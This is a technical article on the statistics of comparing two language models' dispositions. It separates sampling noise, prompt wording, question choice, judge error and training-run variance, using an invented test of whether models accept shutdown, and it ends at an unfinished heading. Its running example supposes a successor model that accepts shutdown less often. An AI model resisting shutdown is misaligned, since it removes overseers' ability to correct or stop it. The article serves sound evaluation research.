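# Separating sampling noise, prompt sensitivity and training variance when comparing the behavior of two language models

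## Three sources of noise in a comparison of two models

Developers and outside researchers test language models for skill, and also for values and dispositions, such as whether a model flatters its users, helps with dangerous requests, or accepts correction and shutdown. The usual test consists of a list of questions, a rule for labeling the answers, and a score. People then compare the scores of two models, or of one model before and after further training, and interpret the gap as a difference in disposition. Some of that gap is always noise, which comes from several sources that a single score doesn't separate.

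Suppose a developer wants to replace a model with a successor. The successor comes from a new recipe, which here means everything the developer fixes by choice in training: the data, the method, the settings and the starting model. The developer asks both models the same 50 questions about accepting shutdown, puts each question in four phrasings, and counts an answer as aligned if the model accepts. The old model accepts in 180 of 200 answers and the successor in 172. The aligned rate has fallen from 90% to 86%, or 4 percentage points. (The case is invented, but Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, built a test of nearly this form, with 30 questions on accepting being stopped or modified and six paraphrases of each.)

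The new recipe may have made models less willing to accept shutdown, but three sources of noise could produce the same 4-point gap even if it hadn't. The first is sampling noise. Models draw their answers at random, so two models with identical inclinations will rarely produce identical counts. The second is prompt sensitivity. The successor may accept shutdown as readily as the old model across all the ways of asking, but less readily in the phrasings the developer happened to write. The third is run variance. Training involves chance, so each model is one of many that its recipe could have produced. The developer may be comparing an old model that accepts shutdown unusually readily for its recipe with a typical product of the new one.

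### How a model draws an answer

Models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which the person running the model can often set. A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so the top-scoring token gets most of the probability. A high temperature narrows the gaps and gives lower-scoring tokens a larger share. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy example of a customer-support program with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

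| Next token | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate the case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask for clarification | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

To pick a token, the software lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a number between 0 and 1, and takes the token whose stretch of the line contains that number. At temperature 1, 0.50 falls in the stretch for looking up the order, and 0.70 falls in the stretch for escalating the case. The software adds the chosen token to the text, the model scores the whole vocabulary again, and the process repeats. An early draw therefore affects everything after it. For example, two answers to a shutdown question may differ at first only in their opening words, "Yes" and "That depends", and then reach opposite conclusions.

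The random numbers used to choose tokens come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by a starting value, the sampling seed. With the same weights, prompt and sampling seed, the model repeats its answer, provided its scores also repeat exactly. Fixing the seed helps with finding bugs but does little for a comparison of two models, because the same random number can select different tokens when the models' probabilities differ even slightly, and because a fixed seed only repeats one draw, which may be lucky or unlucky.

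Many evaluators set the temperature to 0 instead. The formula would then divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary sampling to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces. In this image, greedy decoding takes the largest piece without throwing a dart.

Greedy decoding hides sampling variation without removing it. Suppose the answer to a question depends on one token, accept or refuse, and that at temperature 1 the old model accepts with probability 0.52 and its successor with probability 0.48. At temperature 0 the old model always accepts and the successor always refuses, so the gap grows from 4 percentage points to 100. Greedy decoding can also hide a difference. A model that accepts with probability 0.95 and one that accepts with probability 0.55 look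 identical at temperature 0, although the second would refuse users almost half the time at an ordinary temperature.

Temperature 0 also doesn't guarantee that an answer repeats. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the order of additions can matter. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. Horace He explained how this affects users in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size, which changes with the load, affects the order of the additions. This changes the last digits of the tokens' scores, which *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out is enough to change the top token when two scores are close.

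Some of the best-known models no longer let users set the temperature. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) lists 33 models without temperature control, out of 205 in its catalogue, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Anthropic's releases from Opus 4.7 onward. Some reject the setting, and others accept it but ignore it. Each answer from such a model is one sample drawn at whatever settings the provider uses.

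### Variance and standard error

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how widely a quantity scatters. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the mean for a fair coin is 0.5. Every flip lands 0.5 away from that mean, so the variance of one flip is 0.25. The variances of independent flips add, so the number of heads in 100 flips has a variance of 25. The square root, 5, is the typical distance from the expected 50 heads. That is 5 percent of the flips, so the measured share of heads has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that unlimited flips would give. Halving it takes four times as many flips, so with 400 flips it is 2.5 points.

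For a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, the variance of one flip is $p(1-p)$, and the standard error of the share of heads in $n$ flips is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The answers about shutdown can be treated as coin flips. If both models accept with the same probability, 0.88 (the average of their two scores), each score, from 200 answers, has a standard error of 2.3 points. The gap between the scores includes the sampling noise of both, so its variance is twice as large and its standard error is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 3.2 points. Two models with the same inclination would differ by 4 points or more, in either direction, about one time in four. By the usual convention, a gap is statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here means more than 6 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, does the same calculation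 for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. If two models each solve about half of them and their scores are treated as independent, a gap must be about 11 points to be significant.

Treating the answers as flips of a single coin is only an approximation, because a model's acceptance rate can differ across the fifty questions. A question that a model accepts 99% of the time contributes a variance of about 0.01 per answer, compared with 0.25 for a question it accepts half the time. A model that always accepts on 45 of the questions and never on the other 5 scores 90% with no sampling noise. The figure of 3.2 points is therefore the most that sampling alone could contribute at that average rate.

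### Wordings

Here, a question is one item that probes a behavior, and a wording is one way of putting it. "Would you accept being shut down by your operator?" and "Your operator decides to switch you off. Do you go along with it?" are two wordings of one question. The format is also part of the wording. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) put the same opinion-survey questions to models in five formats. The reference version asked for a number from 1 to the number of options. Of the other four, one asked which statement was closer to the model's own view, one opened with the remark that there is no right answer, one replaced the numbers with letters, and one listed the options in reverse order.

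Different wordings of a question are different token sequences, even if a person may treat them as the same question, and the model's next-token probabilities depend on the whole sequence. The same wording gives the same probabilities, apart from rounding, so the randomness comes from the evaluator's choice of one or a few wordings out of hundreds that would have worked.

Prompt wording distorts a comparison when it affects the two models differently. If a wording raised both models' acceptance rates by 3 points, the difference between them would stay the same. But suppose the old model accepts 92% of the time with wording A and 88% with wording B, while its successor accepts 88% with A and 92% with B. Both average 90%, but an evaluator who uses only wording A will find the successor 4 points worse, and one who uses only wording B will find it 4 points better. Repeating either test a thousand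 times would give the same result.

### Two runs of one recipe

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its scores. A training run carries out a recipe once from start to finish and produces one set of weights. Developers usually begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text, and follow it with post-training, in which examples and rewards shape how it answers people.

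The training seed controls several random choices. Pretraining starts from random initial weights. The order of the training data is also random, which matters because each update builds on the weights left by the previous one. Some recipes also use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), the pretraining seed sets both the initial weights and the data order, while the post-training seed sets only the order of the examples, because post-training starts from existing weights. If post-training adds a small set of new weights, as the common method LoRA does, those weights also need random starting values.

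Two runs with the same training seed can end with different weights, because the seed does not control every source of chance. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) separates the deliberate, algorithmic sources from those in the hardware and software, which include the rounding described above. A difference in the last digit of one weight slightly changes the next update, which changes the one after it, and over many thousands of updates the two runs drift apart.

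Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely, adds another source of variance. The model samples those answers at random, so two runs on identical data produce different answers, which earn different rewards and change the weights in different ways. *Why2Speak* (2026) therefore warns against treating a single reinforcement learning run as representative of its reward. This sampling noise becomes part of the weights, so changing the temperature or sampling seed later cannot remove it.

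People often conclude that recipe B is worse than recipe A because A scored $x$ and B scored $y$. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) points out that this assumes a second run of A would score $x$ again, and compares running A twice to measuring one object twice with a ruler before claiming that two objects differ in length.

Whether run variance counts as noise depends on what the developer wants to know. If the successor came out of an unlucky run, its weights really are less accepting of shutdown and its users will encounter that behavior, but the developer can't conclude that the new recipe caused it. Run variance can therefore be ignored when deciding whether to release these particular weights, but not when deciding whether to keep the recipe or writing a paper about what a training method does to a model's values.

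### Why averaging over one source leaves the others in place

The easiest way to reduce the error is to collect more answers to each prompt, but this reduces only the sampling part. Suppose that sampling gives one model's score a standard error of 2.3 points, as above, and that models from different runs of its recipe vary around their average with a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure). Independent variances add, so as an estimate of what the recipe produces, the score has a standard error of $\sqrt{2.3^2 + 3^2}$, or 3.8 points. If the developer collects 100 answers to every prompt instead of one, the sampling part falls to 0.23 points, but the total falls only to 3.0, a reduction of about a fifth.

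Sampling more answers from the same weights gives a more precise estimate of the rate for those weights only, just as 100 answers to one wording estimate the rate for that wording only. The developer needs more wordings to average out the effect of the wording, and more training runs, which cost far more, to average out the effect of the run. A small error bar computed from many answers can therefore be correct but apply to a narrower question than the one the developer asked.

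### Questions and judges

Variation from the choice of questions can be mistaken for any of these sources. The model that always accepts on 45 of the developer's 50 shutdown questions and never on the other 5 has no sampling noise. Another 50 questions from the same pool might still include 3 on which it never accepts, or 8, and its score would typically move by about 4 points. Giving both models the same questions removes the variation they share, but not the variation from questions on which they differ. Wang describes two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. The choice of questions could easily account for that gap. A careless paraphrase may also change what a question asks, which makes a difference between two questions look like sensitivity to phrasing.

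The other source is the judge, usually a second language model that reads each answer and labels it. A judge can give the same answer different labels. When an evaluator repeats the whole test, both the answers and the labels are new, so inconsistency in the judge's labels looks like variation in the model's answers. Kaplan separates the two by having the judge label the same answers twice.

A judge's consistent errors matter less in a comparison, because a judge that is equally harsh on both models shifts both scores alike. This no longer holds if the successor writes in a different style and the judge's errors depend on style. A change of style can also move the score when the judge makes no errors. Kaplan's test sorts replies about shutdown into acceptance, conditional acceptance and refusal, and counts only plain acceptance as aligned. If the successor always agrees to be shut down but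 has started adding "provided that my operator has authorized it", its aligned rate will drop.

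## The statistical model of a behavioral difference

An equation with a separate term for each source of noise makes it possible to work out how much each one contributes to a comparison. Suppose the developer in the shutdown example runs each recipe $J$ times, asks every resulting model the same $I$ questions, puts each question in $V$ wordings, and collects $S$ answers to each wording. An answer scores 1 if the model accepts shutdown and 0 if it doesn't. The score of a single answer is then a sum of seven terms:

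$$y_{mjivs} = \mu_m + R_{mj} + Q_i + (MQ)_{mi} + W_{iv} + (MW)_{miv} + E_{mjivs}$$

The subscripts identify the answer as sample $s$ of wording $v$ of question $i$, from the model that run $j$ of recipe $m$ produced.

### The terms

The recipe mean, $\mu_m$, is the average score that models from recipe $m$ would get over unlimited training runs, questions, wordings and samples. The new recipe's effect on acceptance of shutdown is the difference between the two recipe means.

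The run effect, $R_{mj}$, is the difference between one model and the average of its recipe. A model with a run effect of +0.03 accepts shutdown 3 percentage points more often than its recipe's average on every question. Runs are nested in recipes, so the first run of the old recipe does not correspond to the first run of the new one.

The question effect, $Q_i$, measures how readily models in general agree to what question $i$ proposes. Almost any model will agree more readily to an hour's pause than to the deletion of its weights. The recipe-by-question effect, $(MQ)_{mi}$, measures how far recipe $m$ departs from that general pattern on question $i$. For example, models from the new recipe might agree to a pause as readily as the old ones but agree to deletion less often.

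Wordings have analogous effects within each question. The wording effect, $W_{iv}$, is the shift that a phrasing causes in all models, and the recipe-by-wording effect, $(MW)_{miv}$, is the additional shift it causes in models from one recipe. Wordings are nested in questions because the third phrasing of the question about a pause is unrelated to the third phrasing of the question about deletion.

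The sampling residual, $E_{mjivs}$, is whatever varies when the same weights get the same prompt again. For a prompt that a model accepts 90% of the time, the residual has a variance of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ and a standard deviation of 0.30. The residual also includes any inconsistency in how a judge labels the answers.

The model treats every term except the recipe means as an independent random draw with an average of zero. The variances of these draws, $\sigma_R^2$, $\sigma_Q^2$, $\sigma_{MQ}^2$ and so on, are the variance components. A sum of this kind only approximates yes-or-no data, because the sum can go above 1 or below 0 and an acceptance rate can't. The approximation often makes little difference. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, fitted a similar model to scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test,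 and attributed 72% of the variance in the average score to differences among questions within a subject. In a version of the model that keeps rates between 0 and 1, differences among questions were also the largest source of variance, at 71%.

### What a paired comparison removes

In a paired comparison both recipes' models answer the same questions in the same wordings. Averaging all the answers from one recipe gives

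$$\bar y_m = \mu_m + \bar R_m + \bar Q + \overline{MQ}_m + \bar W + \overline{MW}_m + \bar E_m$$

where a bar marks an average. The question and wording averages, $\bar Q$ and $\bar W$, carry no subscript $m$, because both recipes faced the same questions and wordings. They cancel when the developer subtracts one recipe's average from the other's:

$$D = (\mu_2 - \mu_1) + (\bar R_2 - \bar R_1) + (\overline{MQ}_2 - \overline{MQ}_1) + (\overline{MW}_2 - \overline{MW}_1) + (\bar E_2 - \bar E_1)$$

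If the test contains many questions about deletion, both scores fall but the difference between them does not change. The recipe-by-question and recipe-by-wording interactions do not cancel in this way, because each is specific to one recipe. If the new recipe makes models refuse deletion requests in particular, a test with many deletion questions will exaggerate the difference, even though both recipes faced the same test.

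Wang expresses the benefit of pairing through the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. For models $A$ and $B$ on the same questions,

$$\text{Var}[A - B] = \text{Var}[A] + \text{Var}[B] - 2\,\text{Cov}[A, B]$$

Leaving wordings and sampling aside, each model's scores vary across questions with variance $\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_{MQ}^2$. The two models share the $\sigma_Q^2$ part, which is their covariance, so the difference between their scores has variance $2\sigma_{MQ}^2$, however much the questions differ in general. On HumanEval, a gap between two separately analyzed scores has to reach 11 or 12 points to be significant. Wang finds that pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and that pairing together with averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

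Pairing helps less when the interactions are large, and in one study of AI preferences they were very large. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) presented eight models with 15 outcomes, including shutdown, weight deletion and loss of memory between conversations. Hung used five instruments, each a different format for eliciting a preference, on every outcome, with five repetitions. With one instrument, the model chose between two described states. With another, it gave the rate at which it would trade one outcome for another, and with a third, it predicted its own choice. Three models gave too few usable answers to be included in the main analysis. Among the other five, 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model from another was specific to the combination of model, instrument and outcome, and only 12.4% would remain if the instrument changed. In simulated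 data with no instrument effect, the combination's share stayed below 36.5% in 95% of cases, so chance doesn't explain the result.

These instruments differ from each other much more than two paraphrases do. Hung also standardized the scores within each model and instrument, so the figure reflects how a model ranks the outcomes but not its overall level. The figure is better read as a warning about changes of format than as an estimate of $\sigma_{MW}$ for ordinary rewording. Still, giving all the models the same instrument would have hidden the problem, because each instrument would have produced a clean paired comparison.

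### The variance of the difference

The variance of $D$ follows from two rules. The average of $n$ independent draws has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, and the difference between two independent averages has the sum of their variances. One recipe's average contains $J$ run effects, $I$ recipe-by-question effects, $IV$ recipe-by-wording effects and $JIVS$ sampling residuals. If the components are the same size for both recipes, then

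$$\text{Var}(D) = \frac{2\sigma_R^2}{J} + \frac{2\sigma_{MQ}^2}{I} + \frac{2\sigma_{MW}^2}{IV} + \frac{2\sigma_E^2}{JIVS}$$

The square root of this variance is the standard error of the measured difference. More samples per question shrink only the sampling term. More questions shrink every term except the run term, which only more training runs can shrink.

The model sets two further interactions to zero. A run-by-question effect would mean that two models from the same recipe differ in which questions they accept, as well as in how often they accept overall. It would add $2\sigma_{RQ}^2/(JI)$ to the variance. A run-by-wording effect would add $2\sigma_{RW}^2/(JIV)$. Evidence on the run-by-question effect is mixed. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) reports that separate reinforcement learning runs from one base model tend to improve on the same problems, so one finished model is a better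 predictor of where a new run will improve than any signal available before training. That finding concerns problem-solving. On safety, the jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues, cited in the previous section, found that identically trained models fail on different attacks. With one run per recipe, the omission has little effect on the standard error, because a run-by-question effect then cannot be distinguished from a recipe-by-question effect and inflates the estimate of $\sigma_{MQ}$. With several runs, the formula would underestimate the standard error.

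The formula also assumes that every question has its own wordings. Many evaluators instead write a handful of templates and apply each one to every question, so wordings are crossed with questions. Liu and colleagues did this with their five survey formats. If the new recipe's models respond badly to a template, they do so on every question, which adds a recipe-by-template term, $2\sigma_{MT}^2/V$, that more questions cannot reduce. Messing's model has such a term because its prompt variants are crossed with items.

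Judges raise the same problem, because adding questions does not remove a judge's bias against one model's style from the measured difference. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this with 350,000 judgments of 42 systems by nine judge models on a scale from 0 to 5. With a single judge and an unlimited number of questions, two systems would still have to differ by 0.40 to 1.09 points, depending on the benchmark, for the difference to be significant. The median of 60 improvements that Anand collected from published papers was 0.28 points. The limit came from scoring each answer separately. When a judge picked the better of two answers, the system-by-judge term almost vanished, though a system's answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when it was shown first than when it was shown second.

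### An invented comparison

Suppose the developer has trained each recipe once and tested both models on 40 shutdown questions, with five wordings of each question and ten answers per wording, for a total of 2,000 answers per model. The old model accepts shutdown 80% of the time and its successor 76%. Suppose the developer also somehow knows the variance components, with standard deviations $\sigma_R = 0.03$, $\sigma_{MQ} = 0.10$, $\sigma_{MW} = 0.15$ and $\sigma_E = 0.30$. All of these numbers are invented.

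| Term | Calculation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 2 × 0.03² / 1 | 0.001800 | 69% |
| Recipe-by-question | 2 × 0.10² / 40 | 0.000500 | 19% |
| Recipe-by-wording | 2 × 0.15² / 200 | 0.000225 | 9% |
| Sampling | 2 × 0.30² / 2,000 | 0.000090 | 3% |
| Total | | 0.002615 | 100% |

The square root of the total is 0.051, so the standard error is 5.1 points. The 4-point drop is 0.8 standard errors, and two recipes with the same mean would produce a gap at least that large about 43% of the time. A developer who counts only sampling noise gets a standard error of 0.95 points, the square root of 0.000090. The drop is then 4.2 standard errors, and identical models would produce a gap at least that large about once in 40,000 comparisons.

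The run component has the smallest standard deviation of the four but contributes the most variance to the estimated difference. For a single answer, the sampling residual is ten times as large as the run effect, but the developer averages over 2,000 answers and only one run. Raising the number of answers per wording from 10 to 1,000 would cut the standard error only from 5.1 points to 5.0. Even with unlimited questions, wordings and samples, it would be 4.2 points, which is $\sqrt{2} \times 3$.

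These figures already include the reduction in standard error from pairing. If questions in general varied with a standard deviation of $\sigma_Q = 0.20$ and wordings with $\sigma_W = 0.10$ (also invented), and the developer had given each model its own set of 40 questions, the standard error would have been 6.9 points.

Testing on more items can make confidence intervals less reliable if a developer ignores the error from using a single prompt and judge. In Messing's simulations, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, because the intervals narrowed while that error stayed the same.

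Sampling noise can be larger than training variance. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) separates the two in comparisons of training recipes for problem-solving. With four samples per problem, the score of a single run had a standard deviation of 0.0142. With unlimited samples, only the contribution of training would have remained, at 0.0053. Training therefore made up about 14% of the variance, and taking more samples was the most efficient way to improve the comparison. This could have lowered the smallest difference the design could reliably detect from 0.033 to 0.012, but no further, because more samples don't reduce training variance. The shares depend on the sizes of the components and on what the evaluator has already averaged over, so one study's shares don't carry over to another design.

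### One run per recipe

The developer in the example cannot estimate $\sigma_R$ from the test. With $J = 1$, the recipe mean and the run effect appear in every answer only as the sum $\mu_m + R_{m1}$. The 80% and 76% scores could come from an old recipe with a mean of 80% and a new recipe with a mean of 76%, with both runs exactly average. They could also come from two recipes that both have a mean of 78%, with the old run 2 points above that mean and the new run 2 points below. Under the model, every answer has the same probability in both cases, on every question and wording, so no analysis of the answers can tell the cases apart.

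The other components are easier to deal with. The developer can compute the difference between the two models on each of the 40 questions. These differences scatter because of the recipe-by-question effect, the recipe-by-wording effect and sampling, and the developer can calculate a standard error directly from their scatter without separating the three. In the example, it would be 2.9 points. The run effect shifts all 40 differences by the same amount, so it adds nothing to the scatter, and a paired significance test on the questions cannot account for it. The developer has to estimate $\sigma_R$ from repeated training or outside evidence, using methods covered in the next section.

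*Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects* (Brennan, 2017), by a specialist in educational testing, calls this kind of situation the problem of one. When every person taking a test answers a single essay prompt, the data cannot separate how well a person writes from how well that person does on that prompt, and the test looks more reliable than it is. Repeating the study doesn't help if each repetition also uses one prompt. Brennan's examples include testing bodies that cite high correlations from many analyses, each with a single, different prompt. A smaller side study in which people answer at least two prompts can help separate the two effects. Without one, Brennan recommends reporting the range of possible values instead of one precise figure.

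For language models, this remedy means training the same recipe several times. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained and released 25 copies of BERT, a widely used language model from Google, with different initial weights and data orders. On most tasks the original BERT scored within the range of the 25. It beat every copy on a test of whether two questions mean the same, and did worse than all of them on a reading-comprehension test. Sellam and colleagues suggest that either chance or small differences in the training setup could explain these exceptions. A researcher who had only the original could not have known that these two scores were unusual.

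### Random and fixed factors

The practice of splitting measurement error into components comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and his colleagues introduced in 1963 and set out in full in a 1972 book. Until then, educational testing had usually treated a test score as a true score plus a single error term. Cronbach and his colleagues divided the error among the conditions that could have been different, which they called facets, such as the essay prompt, the rater and the day.

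Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, distinguishes a generalizability study, which estimates the variance components from data in which the facets vary, from a decision study, which uses those components to project the error of other designs, such as ones with more prompts or fewer raters, before they are run. The formula for $\text{Var}(D)$ does the calculation of a decision study, with recipes in place of test-takers. Brennan also distinguishes absolute error, which matters when a person's score has to be accurate in itself, from relative error, which matters when the aim is to rank people who took the same test. The general difficulty of the prompts contributes to absolute error but cancels out of relative error, as it does in a paired comparison.

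A facet is random if the levels in the test stand for a larger set to which the conclusion should apply, and fixed if the conclusion covers only the levels tested. The investigator decides which it is, and the decision changes the error. In Brennan's invented example, one investigator gives people three essay prompts with two raters and wants to know how well they write in general. Prompts are therefore random, and the reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0.74. A second investigator has the same variance components and design but would always reuse the same three prompts. Prompts are now fixed, and the coefficient rises to 0.88. If someone does unusually well on one of the three prompts, that counts as error in the first case and as part of the person's true score in the second. The test is the same in both cases, but the second investigator can't draw conclusions about other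 prompts.

The same choice arises with questions for language models. In Wang's example, the questions on a driving test are public, so someone preparing for it cares only about those questions and can ignore the variation from choosing them. A developer testing whether a model accepts shutdown can seldom ignore this variation, because users and operators will raise the subject in situations the test doesn't contain. Treating every facet as fixed makes the error zero by definition, which Brennan considers nonsensical because no measurement is that precise. An evaluator comes close to this by running one list of prompts at temperature 0 and reporting the score without an error bar.

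*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) gives a rule for language models that an evaluator can apply before seeing any data. A facet is random if its levels are interchangeable and the reported result doesn't specify one. It is fixed if the result specifies the level. Papers usually report accuracy without specifying the phrasing of the prompt, so wording is random. They do specify the number of solved examples in the prompt, as in "two-shot accuracy", so that number is fixed, and each value needs its own comparison.

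Averaging over a facet that should be treated as fixed can hide a reversal between two models. In Li and Ni's data, Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B scored 3.8 points below Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on the multiple-choice test ARC-Easy when the prompt contained no solved examples, but 16.6 points above it with two examples. Averaging the two settings put Qwen ahead by 6.4 points, which describes neither setting. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals across four benchmarks, and averaging produced a single winner in 15 of them. They advise treating a facet as fixed when in doubt, because separating two settings that agree loses only some statistical power. This advice suits settings that an evaluator can list in full, but not prompt wordings, because treating the five phrasings at hand as fixed would limit the conclusion to those five.

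Messing classifies the factors in a similar way for a different reason. Questions and prompt variants are random because evaluators want conclusions about all the prompts they might have written. The language models are fixed because people choose them deliberately and rarely want to generalize to a population of models. The statistical model in this section treats recipes as fixed for the same reason. Training runs are harder to classify, and evaluators disagree about whether they are fixed or random.

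### Weights or recipe

Most comparisons of language models leave out variance between training runs. Wang notes in passing that training "is not typically considered a noise", but that over a small number of training steps it can produce more noise than signal.

A serious argument for leaving out training variance is that users of a released model deal with one set of weights, so other runs the developer could have made are irrelevant to them. Gui (2026) takes this position for automated essay scoring in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*. Gui calls a deployed system "a frozen realization of the training procedure" and assigns the randomness of training to the development stage, outside the error of the measurement. The study therefore fixed the training seed and varied the design of the scoring system. Gui accepts that seeds could count as a facet in other settings.

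Another argument against treating training runs as random draws is that developers can choose among them. *From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025) describes a disagreement between Ulmer and colleagues, who want researchers to judge significance from several training runs, and Steven Bethard, who warns against using random seeds this way because developers should optimize the seed like any other setting. Sälevä and colleagues favor measuring the variation, and treat further training as a draw from all the weights it could have produced. Bethard's argument has some force for ability scores, since a developer might train five models and release the best, but less for dispositions. A developer who picks the run with the best coding score still leaves its acceptance of shutdown to chance, unless the two are correlated.

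The argument for including run variance is that decisions about the next model and research papers on training methods both depend on claims about training recipes. Sellam and colleagues distinguish an artifact, meaning one trained model, from the procedure that made it, and argue that evidence about the artifact doesn't automatically carry over to the procedure. Brennan makes a related point about automated essay scorers. The owner of a scoring engine may care about that engine alone, but a customer may reasonably want to know how any such engine would perform, including one trained on a different, equally representative set of essays. He also objects to comparisons that treat human raters as a random sample and the engine as fixed, because they count random variation against only the humans.

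A claim about what a training recipe does relies on a hypothetical population of runs, even if nobody ever trains a frontier model twice from the same recipe. "The new data made the model less accepting of shutdown" implies that training again with the new data would tend to have the same effect. If the developer doesn't believe that, the comparison offers no guidance for the next model.

The two recipes in a comparison often share a starting point, which removes part of the run variance. If the developer applies two post-training methods to the same pretrained weights, random variation from pretraining affects both models and mostly cancels, as a question effect does. The random variation from the two post-training runs remains, along with any tendency of those particular weights to respond better to one method. Sellam and colleagues call a study paired when each pretrained checkpoint receives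 both treatments, and they repeat the pair over many checkpoints so that the conclusion applies to more than one starting point. If the two recipes share nothing, Sellam and colleagues assume that the run effects are uncorrelated, and the term $2\sigma_R^2/J$ in the formula depends on this assumption.

In the invented example, the same 4-point drop supports some claims and fails to support others:

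| Claim that the drop should support | Noise that counts | Standard error | Drop in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new weights accept shutdown less often on these exact prompts | Sampling | 0.95 points | 4.2 |
| They do so on these questions, however worded | Also wordings | 1.8 points | 2.3 |
| They do so on questions of this kind | Also questions | 2.9 points | 1.4 |
| The new recipe produces models that accept shutdown less often | Also training runs | 5.1 points | 0.8 |

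Even without run variance, the new weights' drop on shutdown questions in general is not significant. The standard error for that claim is three times the naive one, so the drop is only 1.4 standard errors. It passes the usual threshold only if the developer limits the claim to the 40 questions on the list. The developer could reach a firmer conclusion about the weights by writing more questions, which takes little effort. A firmer conclusion about the recipe would need more training runs.

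## Estimating the components from limited data

The formula for the variance of a measured difference requires a value for each component. These values were assumed in the invented comparison of the two shutdown recipes, but in practice a developer has to estimate them from test scores. Statisticians mostly use one of three methods: analysis of variance, restricted maximum likelihood or a Bayesian hierarchical model. The resulting estimates can differ widely when data are limited, although they agree closely when data are plentiful.

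### Mean squares

Suppose the developer trains the old recipe three times and asks each of the three models the same 100 shutdown prompts, going through the whole list four times. The acceptance rates, again invented, are these percentages:

| Training run | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 82 | 84 | 85 | 85 |
| 2 | 91 | 85 | 89 | 87 | 88 |
| 3 | 78 | 85 | 83 | 82 | 82 |

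Within a row, the weights and the prompts stay the same, so only sampling noise can make the scores differ. The scores of run 1 lie 4, −3, −1 and 0 points from their average, and the squares of these deviations sum to 26. Runs 2 and 3 contribute 20 and 26, for a total of 72. Analysis of variance divides this total by the number of deviations that are free to vary, called the degrees of freedom. Each row has three, because its four deviations must sum to zero, so the three rows have nine. The within-run mean square is therefore 72/9, or 8.

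The run averages lie 0, 3 and −3 points from the overall average of 85. Their squares add up to 18, and dividing by two degrees of freedom gives 9. The developer multiplies this by 4, the number of scores behind each average, to get a between-run mean square of 36. The multiplication puts the two mean squares on the same scale, so that if the runs did not differ at all, both would estimate the sampling variance of a single pass, $\sigma_P^2$. Real differences between runs raise only the second one. Averaged over many repetitions of the study,

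$$\text{MS}_{\text{within}} = \sigma_P^2, \qquad \text{MS}_{\text{between}} = \sigma_P^2 + 4\sigma_R^2$$

The estimate of $\sigma_R^2$ is $(36 - 8)/4 = 7$, so the standard deviation between runs is about 2.6 points. The three run averages have a standard deviation of 3 points, which is slightly too high because each average still contains sampling noise. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) describe the same effect in tests of AI agents in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Two tasks on which an agent has the same chance of success will usually show different pass rates after a limited number of attempts.

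Similar subtractions yield the interaction components. For each wording of each question, the developer takes the difference between the two models' acceptance rates, then computes one mean square for the differences among questions and another for the differences among wordings of the same question. With $V$ wordings per question and $S$ answers per wording, these average

$$\text{MS}_{\text{questions}} = 2\left(\frac{\sigma_E^2}{S} + \sigma_{MW}^2 + V\sigma_{MQ}^2\right), \qquad \text{MS}_{\text{wordings}} = 2\left(\frac{\sigma_E^2}{S} + \sigma_{MW}^2\right)$$

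The components assumed in the invented comparison, with five wordings and ten answers, would give mean squares of about 0.163 and 0.063. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by $2 \times 5$ recovers the assumed $\sigma_{MQ}^2$ of 0.01. The developer can estimate $\sigma_E^2$ from the spread of repeated answers to one prompt, then subtract its contribution from the second mean square to find $\sigma_{MW}^2$. With only one answer per wording, there is no such spread, so the sampling and wording components can't be separated.

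### Negative estimates

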